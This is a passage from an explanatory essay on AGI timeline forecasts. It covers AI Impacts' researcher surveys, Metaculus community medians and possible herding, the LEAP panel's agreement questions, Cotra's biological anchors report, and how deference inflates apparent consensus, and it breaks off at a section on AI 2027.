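He is much surer that summaries should show how far respondents disagree. In the merged data, a quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. In the answers about FAOL alone, many respondents think it almost impossible by 2080 or 2100 and many think it almost certain, so few hold the average view. Part of this disagreement must come from the question formats, because someone who gave a late date in one format might have given an earlier one in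 the other.

AI Impacts' charts show a sample of individual curves and a narrow band around the average curve. The band indicates how precisely the survey measured the average, so it narrowed in 2023 because the sample grew. A casual reader could easily mistake this for growing agreement among researchers. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

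Researchers may underestimate how much they disagree. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of when HLMI would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot". Yet when researchers were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, about 15% gave a year at most seven years away, and about 15% gave one at least 50 years away.

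### Why 2047 is the figure people quote

Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, but other writers mostly repeat the earlier one. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the paper. Of the seven that reported a date for either milestone, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

Seven articles are a small sample, but there are good reasons to expect the same pattern elsewhere. HLMI sounds like what most people mean by AGI, and more than twice as many respondents answered the question about it (1,714, compared with 774 for FAOL). A date within most readers' lifetimes is also more interesting than one in the next century. Adamczewski points out that writers can also pick whichever of the two figures suits them. Judging by their titles, three of the six articles that gave only HLMI are about catastrophic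 or existential risk from AI, a subject that seems more pressing if HLMI is due in 2047. This doesn't show that any writer chose HLMI for that reason, and some may have copied the number they had seen most often.

Repeating the 2047 date creates an apparent consensus. A reader who sees it in six places may take it for six pieces of evidence, but all six come from one question in one survey. If writers quoted 2116 as often as 2047, the same reader would conclude that researchers have no settled view about when machines will be able to do all human work.

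### Who answers

Most people who receive an invitation don't reply, and those who do may hold unusual opinions. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate, because researchers who don't worry about AI's risks might never have opened it. AI Impacts replied to such criticism in October 2025 that its invitation had described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that it had paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. It also cited research suggesting that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people can expect a response rate of around 10%.

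Its best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole group, so an influx of worried researchers can't explain that median. The one clear imbalance that AI Impacts found would make the published date for HLMI too late, because people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

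Whom a survey invites may affect its results more than who replies. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that forecasts differed between the conferences, with the earliest dates at one devoted to human-level AI. AI Impacts surveys a broader group of authors, but it finds them through their publications, and the companies that build the most advanced models now publish less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from those companies.

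Those researchers may well expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth in its own abilities, though with so few interviews the difference is only suggestive.

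The answers behind the 2042 figure were 21 months old when it appeared. A more recent poll gives much earlier dates, though for a different milestone. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years. Yet 52.4% of the whole sample said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must hold both views. Two years of rapid progress presumably explain some of the gap from 2042. But Cybernews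 also used an easier definition, offered ranges of years to choose from and questioned a different and much smaller group, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from researchers changing their minds.

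## Metaculus and the LEAP panel: forecasting in view of other forecasters

Researchers who take part in AI Impacts' surveys answer without seeing anyone else's answers. Two other well-known sources of AGI dates are the forecasting website Metaculus, which shows people the group's current forecast before they add their own, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members what the panel itself will come to believe. Both give forecasters good reason to pay attention to one another, which makes it harder to tell how much evidence their agreement provides.

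### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast. The site encourages people to give their reasons in comments that others can read. On a question about a date, each person spreads probability over the possible years. They can change their forecast any time before the question closes, which is around 2200 for the AGI questions.

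Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts but no extra weight to people with good track records. It leaves out bots by default. Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a second forecast that took account of skill. On questions resolved in 2021, the two were almost equally accurate, with average squared errors of 0.107 and 0.108.

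The weighting can move the median even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose five forecasts, from oldest to newest, are 2045, 2040, 2035, 2030 and 2029. The ordinary median is 2035, but counting the two newest forecasts twice would make it 2030. Metaculus uses different weights, but they have the same kind of effect, so many new forecasters joining can shift the date even if everyone else keeps the same forecast.

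Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones. This is a sensible guard against an information cascade, but it no longer protects the AGI questions, which have been open since 2020. Anyone forecasting on them today can look at the median first, unless they have chosen to hide it in their settings. Looking is usually a good idea, since the community prediction often beats any individual forecaster. Metaculus staff have acknowledged that a user who copied it on every question would score well.

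### What the two AGI questions require

The older question dates from January 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American school exam, and learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge. Language models have made the first three look fairly easy. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the betting site Manifold, one trader bet against it because of the video game and the requirement that one system do everything.

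The second question, about "general" AI, followed in August 2020. Manifold's version for bettors, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, quotes its first requirement, a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio as well as text. The other requirements involve robotics, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and programming problems. The robotics requirement makes the question stricter than many people's idea of AGI, since a system that did all office work but could not assemble a model car would fail. But a system could pass every test and still be unable to hold down a job, because none of the tests involves weeks of independent work.

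### Six years of moving dates

These are the medians at various times since the questions opened:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
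| April 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |

The 2020 and 2023 dates for weakly general AI come from the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), and Rose Hadshar gives both dates for October 2022. Most of the later dates come from Metaculus itself, including its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

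Both dates moved decades earlier between 2020 and 2024. In December 2024 the median for weakly general AI was two years away, and it was still two years away, to within two weeks, in October 2025, April 2026 and June 2026. A forecaster who gives the event the same chance in every coming year will produce this pattern, as with the radioactive atom. The question's requirements may also help explain it. An AI company gains little from teaching its best model an old video game and documenting the result, so the median may partly reflect when forecasters expect somebody to run the tests.

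Between February and October 2025, the forecast date for general AI moved later by more than three years. Over the next six months, it moved about ten months earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved about six months later. By June 2026, both dates had moved later again.

The two medians did not move together, which is mild evidence that forecasters pay attention to what each question requires rather than simply expressing a mood about AI. The evidence is only mild because the two groups of forecasters are not identical and their membership changes. Between February and August 2025, 242 people joined the question about general AI, and their forecasts counted for more than older ones. Some of that year's slippage could therefore come from new forecasters rather than from existing ones changing their minds.

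The range around the median has also narrowed. In October 2025 the community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028 and a 75% chance by June 2045, a gap of almost 17 years. By June 2026, according to Metaculus, the gap was about 12 years, from March 2029 to June 2041, although the median had moved by only four months. Forecasters may have learned something that made both very early and very late dates seem less likely. They may also have moved their forecasts towards the median that Metaculus showed them. The public figures are not enough to separate these two explanations.

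### Do Metaculus forecasters herd?

Critics have long suspected that lazy users collect points by forecasting close to the median. A volunteer researcher looked for signs of this in 626 resolved yes-or-no questions. If later forecasters mostly copied earlier ones, the middle half of the forecasts should get narrower as more people joined, but it didn't. It spanned an average of about 19 percentage points with two forecasters, 22 with four and 21 with 32. The median also kept moving, by an average of about 7 points as the number of forecasters rose from 16 to 32.

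Another user looked at the exact numbers people entered and found that they favour multiples of five and the current median, even when the median isn't a multiple of five. Few people would independently arrive at a number like 37%, so at least some of them are probably copying the median.

Forecasters who copy the median leave it unchanged but make it harder for others to move. If ten people forecast and twenty more copy their median, a newcomer with new evidence has to outweigh thirty people instead of ten. It also looks as if thirty people thought about the question, when only ten did.

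The first analysis could have missed herding that was as common at the start as later. It also covered only questions due to resolve within a year, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right. On the AGI questions they may wait for decades, so they have less to lose by copying and less chance to learn that copying was a mistake.

Individual forecasts, each recorded with its time and the median displayed at that moment, would do much to settle the matter. A researcher could compare forecasts made just before Metaculus revealed the community prediction with those made just after. If the spread of new forecasts dropped sharply on a day without relevant news, the display would be the likely cause. According to a commenter on *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Metaculus gives user-level data to researchers who ask. An experiment in which the site hid the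 median from a random half of new forecasters would provide even better evidence.

In a similar experiment outside Metaculus, published in 2011, Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and had them estimate each answer five times in a row. Between rounds, some people saw the average of the others' estimates, some saw every individual estimate, and a control group saw nothing. In the groups that received information, the estimates became much less diverse, but the group's overall error did not improve. The true answer tended to end up towards the edge of the range of estimates, where an outsider would be less likely to look for it. People also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

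Metaculus resembles the first of those conditions because it displays a summary of everyone's forecasts. But the people in the experiment saw only numbers, while Metaculus users can also read each other's arguments and may learn from them. The experiment shows that seeing other people's answers can produce agreement without accuracy, but it doesn't show how often this happens on a forecasting site.

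### The LEAP panel and its date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. Each month it surveys a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people who have forecast very accurately in tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, about a quarter of whom work for one of five leading AI companies.

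*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to the uncertainty each expert expressed, so about half would remain even if every expert adopted the same central forecast.

Their professions explained little of the disagreement. In 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, only 32 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the idea that each community has its own date, although it doesn't rule out differences between narrower groups, such as employees of the leading AI companies.

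LEAP asked about AGI in a wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system is measured against human performance in 2025 and must cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A footnote defines AGI differently, as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks.

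The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year they would agree if they ever did, rather than when AGI would exist. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming agreement happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, with the experts putting a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

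The year by which the experts see a 50% chance of agreement is therefore later than 2050. Multiplying by the 80% chance that agreement happens at all lowers their 50% by 2050 to 40%, and their 75% by 2065 to 60%. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough, because it combines medians from two separate answers, but it is probably a better date than 2050 for comparing LEAP with Metaculus.

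There is also the matter of whose opinion decides the question. Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2050. She expects a majority to recognise it with 90% probability if it arrives, and to announce it wrongly with 20% probability if it doesn't. Her chance of agreement by 2050 is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

A colleague who trusts the panel completely and thinks there is a 41% chance of AGI by then gives the same answer. Readers of the published forecast cannot separate the forecasters' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about each other. It is also unclear who will be on the panel in 2050, or whether there will be a panel if LEAP stops in 2028.

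The institute asks the question this way partly because researchers may still disagree in 2030 about how much progress AI has made, but they can count votes, and so can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. The method also discourages stubborn people from simply repeating their own view. But it gives panelists a new reason to pay attention to the group. Other people's opinions are useful on Metaculus only as evidence about AI, whereas panelists answering this LEAP question are forecasting the panel's opinion itself, so a panelist who moves closer to the group may be forecasting well rather than herding.

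LEAP's experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on another question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. The panel rates this on a scale where 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap in nine months. Both groups had seen the same new AI models by then and could also look up the panel's earlier forecasts, which the institute publishes.

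### How a share of votes became a probability

An earlier question shows how easily people misread such a forecast. In its first wave, in 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It then asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, say each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After two readers objected, it changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

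The two numbers can be very different. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 85% of her colleagues would choose the rapid scenario if it came true, and 15% would choose it even if it didn't. On average, she should expect 29% of them to choose it (0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15%). Because the institute scores her by squared error, 29% is also her best answer, even though she believes the chance of rapid progress is 20%. If the institute used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 15%.

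Few people are likely to do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted afterwards that he had answered the wrong question, so the average probably mixes probabilities with shares of votes. Correcting the report could not fix this, because the forecasters had already answered. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, replied that the problem had no large effect on the results because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. That seems fair, since this was only one of 18 questions. But the same mistake reappeared in 2026, in a Forecasting Research Institute article about the AGI question. A heading presents 2050 as the median forecast for AGI itself, although the text below it correctly describes a forecast of the panel's agreement.

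### Four months of argument without agreement

Seeing other people's views does not always draw forecasts together. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran for four months in 2022, ended without consensus. It involved 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. (Accounts differ on which group had 80 members and which had 89.) Participants worked in teams through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

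The groups still disagreed at the end, and according to Hadshar they disagreed most about AI. One question asked when a single system would pass a set of tests much like those on Metaculus, including Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Another question depended on one man's opinion, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. These were the median chances:

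| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

These medians come from small groups, with at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts on the first question and at most 32 and 15 on the second. They also depend on definitions. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a median chance of 13%, less than the chance of Bostrom affirming it by 2050. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world just as profoundly, and Bostrom might well affirm AGI by a less demanding standard.

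Unlike the participants in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, many of these people presumably arrived with settled views. A stranger's estimate may help someone guess an obscure fact, but it is less likely to change the mind of someone who has spent years thinking about AI. Also, no result was going to show either side during the tournament that it was wrong.

Yet the teams did borrow from other forecasts. One team cited Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community prediction as arguments for earlier dates, and suggested that it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people who had studied the subject. Another argument cited AI Impacts' survey. Listing the tournament, Metaculus and AI Impacts as three separate sources therefore counts some of the same opinions more than once. The overlap can't have been large, though, because Metaculus' medians at the time were 2028 and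 2040, both far earlier than the superforecasters' 2060.

By 2026, superforecasters on LEAP gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did. The people and the definition had changed, so this can't show that the experts' arguments eventually persuaded the superforecasters. They may have responded more to events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than experts had.

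### When forecasters consult the same machines

Forecasts can also become more alike if forecasters ask similar AI models, even when they don't see each other's predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models shared most of their errors, and all three overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If the same bias applied to questions such as "Will AGI exist by 2035?", people who relied on these models would all lean towards early dates.

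The paper then tested whether the models had influenced people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts moved towards the answers that the models later gave, but they were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, the remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and a reliable one would have needed around 500 questions.

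People now have much more reason to consult AI. The models in that study were clearly less accurate than the Metaculus community, but Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting competition for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Metaculus can exclude bots from the community prediction, but it still counts a model's answer as a human forecast if a person submits it.

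Success on short-term questions may not carry over to questions about AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Questions about AGI often depend on several conditions, such as whether investment continues.

AI could make each forecaster much more accurate and still make the group's average less accurate. Suppose 100 people have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 (*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters). The error of their average forecast has a variance of about 0.21. Now suppose they all consult AI, which halves each person's variance but raises the correlation to 0.77, the figure for the three models. The variance for the average rises to about 0.39. AI would have to cut each person's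 variance by almost three-quarters for the group to break even. People who also do their own research would presumably have less similar errors than the models do, so the actual loss of accuracy should be smaller.

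## The biological anchors report and deference in the AI safety community

Well before forecasters could consult the same AI models, many people in AI safety relied on the same report. Ajeya Cotra wrote it in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, which probably held most of the money in the field, according to *Biological Anchors*. The report, the main target of Yudkowsky's criticism, became the best-known attempt to calculate a date for transformative AI, and many people adopted its result without working through the calculation.

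### From brains to a date

Cotra asked when an AI project could afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose copies would together count as transformative AI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

She began by estimating how many FLOP a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, so she looked for ways to measure the computation that went into "training" it. She settled on six comparisons, or anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The research group Epoch AI, which summarised the report with her feedback, gives these figures:

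| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, lessons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-sized network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
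| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All animals' neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs to show whether a change has made it better or worse. Labelling a photograph takes a second, while a scientific research project can take months, and longer horizons make training far more expensive. Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

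Next she projected how much computation the best-funded project could buy each year. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

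Slightly simplified, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by year Y is then

P(Y) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(C(Y))

where C(Y) is the computation a project can afford in that year, adjusted for better algorithms, wᵢ is the weight of anchor i, and Fᵢ(C(Y)) is the chance that this much is enough if anchor i is right. If every anchor were a single number, a project with 10³⁴ FLOP would have enough for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, so the probability would be 5 + 15 + 10 = 30%. At 10³⁵ FLOP it would also have enough for the medium-horizon anchor, and the probability would jump to 60%. Cotra gave each anchor a wide range of values, which smooths these jumps into a curve.

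The curve put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It crossed 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's near-term estimates were probably too high, because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She thought its long-term estimates were too low, because researchers would probably find other routes by then.

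### The input that moved the date

The choice of anchors had surprisingly little effect on the report's forecast, although many critics attacked the anchors, one of which counts computations as far back as those of prehistoric worms. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the result barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out.

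The growth rate mattered much more. Cotra's inputs implied that effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP. Reaching it takes ln(3 × 10¹¹) / ln(3.6), or about 21 years, at the slower rate, and about 11 years at the faster one. Cotra's own median was later than the 2041 implied by the slower rate, partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025. An anchor that is ten times too high delays the date by less than two years at either rate.

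Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's figures implied that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a program from 2012 had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't practise on that task directly. Later work found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching the 2012 program was an easy one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

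In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox later replaced Davidson's growth rates with measured ones, the date became 2030, though nobody knows yet whether that is right either. Anyone who had copied the original date had also, probably without knowing it, copied a guess about algorithms that its author considered weak.

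Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, for different reasons. One reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The first was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting AI could soon automate the rest of science. She also thought that short lessons might be enough to train such a system, and she found that her 2020 figure for computation per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. At least part of the ten-year shift therefore came from rethinking the milestone rather than from news about AI.

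### How the report became a shared source

Ajeya Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she described her numbers as "very much in flux". She asked readers not to share the report in ways that lost the detail, such as posting only the main charts on social media.

The report soon became a standard reference. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. Some are duplicates, but their subjects range as far as genetic engineering and how to prepare one's savings for AGI. One reviewer there called the report the best thing ever written about AI timelines. The reviewer thought that everyone should derive their timelines from variations on Cotra's model, and that averaging it with other methods was a mistake.

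Epoch AI guessed in 2022 that few of the people who used the report had read all of it, since it ran to more than 200 pages. It also noted anecdotally that people were already using the results in their work on AI governance. Many readers must have relied on summaries. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew of and said his own best guesses were similar. He wasn't just repeating her, since he had thought about the objections and suspected that the report's dates were too late. Still, treating the two forecasts as separate counts much of the same reasoning twice.

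Karnofsky gave the report's 50% date as about 2055, Epoch AI gave 2052, and Cotra herself rounded it to 2050. Someone who came across these dates separately could easily mistake them for three different forecasts that closely agree.

Summaries also tended to leave out the probabilities. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, reported the revision by giving the new median and urging readers to read Cotra's post. A commenter suggested adding Cotra's 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, so that people wouldn't conclude they were safe until 2040.

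People can use the same model and reach different dates, though. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the inputs he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same spreadsheet can produce 2030 or 2050, people must be starting with an intuition about the date and choosing inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had instead changed his intuitions. An outsider can't easily check which of them is right, but Kokotajlo clearly used some judgement of his own, unlike someone who just copies Cotra's median.

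### Five people, one report

Sam Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who stated a timeline had formed an independent impression. If so, people in the community were treating one another's dates as separate evidence when all of it might come from, say, ten people. He worried that people would become too confident, that the community would come to think it had more or less settled the question, and that groups of friends would converge on a date for no good reason.

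A listener can become overconfident by treating people who rely on the same report as independent sources. Suppose she gives transformative AI by 2050 a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Five acquaintances, all relying on Cotra's report, tell her that it will probably arrive by then. Suppose also that the report's conclusion is twice as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2050 as if it won't. The report should then double her odds to 2 to 4, a chance of 33%. If she treats the acquaintances as five independent sources, she will double her odds five times, to 32 to 4, a chance of 89%.

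She will also be hard to correct. If she later learns that the report contains an error serious enough to make it worthless as evidence, she should go back to 20%. But if she connects the error with only one of her acquaintances, she will undo only one doubling, leaving her at odds of 16 to 4, or 80%.

Her acquaintances' views would deserve more weight if they had each checked the report. If each check multiplied the odds by a further 1.1, her chance would rise to about 45%, still half the chance she gets by counting the report five times.

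Evan Gaensbauer described a real case in a comment on Clarke's post. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability (he no longer remembers which). They believed it because clever people they trusted had said so. He asked a couple of them and learned that the claim had reached them through other clever people from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Gaensbauer had one good source, but hearing the same claim from a dozen people gave him almost no evidence of how good that source was.

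### Whom forum users said they deferred to

Clarke's post also invited readers to take a survey, which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum completed in October 2022. It asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents' own independent impressions, each at least twice as common as any answer below them. Next came Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

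Some of these people relied on similar assumptions and arguments, so the organisers also grouped the answers. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in an Open Philanthropy group, Yudkowsky with MIRI, the institute where he worked, and Kokotajlo in a group of his own. A respondent who listed Cotra, Karnofsky and the report would have drawn mostly on one line of reasoning.

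Even these groups weren't fully separate. Kokotajlo had adapted Cotra's model, and Cotra, the community's most trusted forecaster, was clearly listening to the community. When she revised her median in 2022, she thanked Christiano and Kokotajlo, among others, for discussions behind some of her main changes. She also acknowledged social pressure. Most of her social circle had accepted short timelines, she wrote, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. She saw pressure the other way too, since a large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, and it's hard to say which pressure was stronger.

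The survey fits Clarke's suspicion fairly well, because a few names dominated and several of those people influenced one another. But anyone could take part, and the respondents found it through a post about deference, so they may have thought about the subject more than most forum users. The survey also recorded only the order of people's choices, so someone who copied Cotra's date outright would have given the same first answer as someone who relied on her slightly more than on anyone else.

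The number of people who named themselves is especially hard to interpret. Nobody told respondents how closely they had to examine an argument before it counted as their own view, and people take pride in having their own views. One respondent later suspected that they had claimed an independent view when they really had a mixture of intuitions and opinions picked up from the people around them, and said that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them more than they would have liked.

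### When deference makes sense

Cotra did most of the work on her report over about fourteen months. Someone who has to choose a career by next summer can't do the same, and if they spend half an hour with her spreadsheet, they may well arrive at a worse date than if they had copied hers. If everyone in the community built their own model, they would also have little time for anything else. People who copied Cotra in 2020 adopted a date that now looks too late, but AI researchers surveyed at the time gave even later dates, so deferring to them would hardly have helped.

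The harder problem is choosing whom to trust. Specialists know more about their subject, but a field may attract people who already hold its typical views, as AGI research may have done. Another commenter on Clarke's post gave the example of philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. Communities may also react against sceptics. Geoffrey Miller suggested that when someone like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current methods can't lead to AGI, people in AI safety may become even surer that it is near.

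Asking for arguments instead of dates may not help much. A person who hears that AI is ten years away for certain technical reasons may think they are judging the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the best counterarguments, or never heard them.

Clarke asked people to say whom they were deferring to and how, and to ask the same of anyone who gave them a date. He didn't ask them to stop deferring. For example, someone might say that their median is 2050 because they trust Cotra, but that an hour's thought of their own led them to 2070. A listener can then count Cotra's forecast once and give the 2070 estimate a little weight. If the speaker mentions only 2050, the listener is likely to count Cotra's forecast twice and never learn that the speaker's own thinking pointed to a later date.

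The advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Someone who has repeated Cotra's date for two years may no longer know what they would have thought without it. "I defer to Cotra" is also ambiguous. Suppose someone who gives transformative AI by 2050 an 80% chance learns that Cotra's figure is about 50%. They might adopt 50% or compromise at 65%. They might even become more confident, because a careful researcher takes such an early date seriously. Some people would also rather not explain themselves. Gaensbauer said that when he asked people whom they were deferring to, they mostly didn't answer.

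The names people defer to have probably changed since 2022. In 2026 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten deferred on superintelligence to the blog's author, Scott Alexander, and to the team behind the scenario AI 2027. This is only one person, but Alexander helped write AI 2027, so it is another case of two names that amount to little more than one source. Forecasters who build their own models can also share a source. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, based its original model on METR's time horizon, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates the same kind of trend, so someone who defers to both organisations may be counting the same measurements twice.

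## AI 2027 and the joint revisions of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI takes over its own development within three years. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the people forum users deferred to most often in 2022. The scenario soon reached a much wider audience, and US vice president JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview that May, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report. Its authors have since revised their dates four times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones, and many other forecasters revised theirs the same way at about the same time.

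### The year in the title

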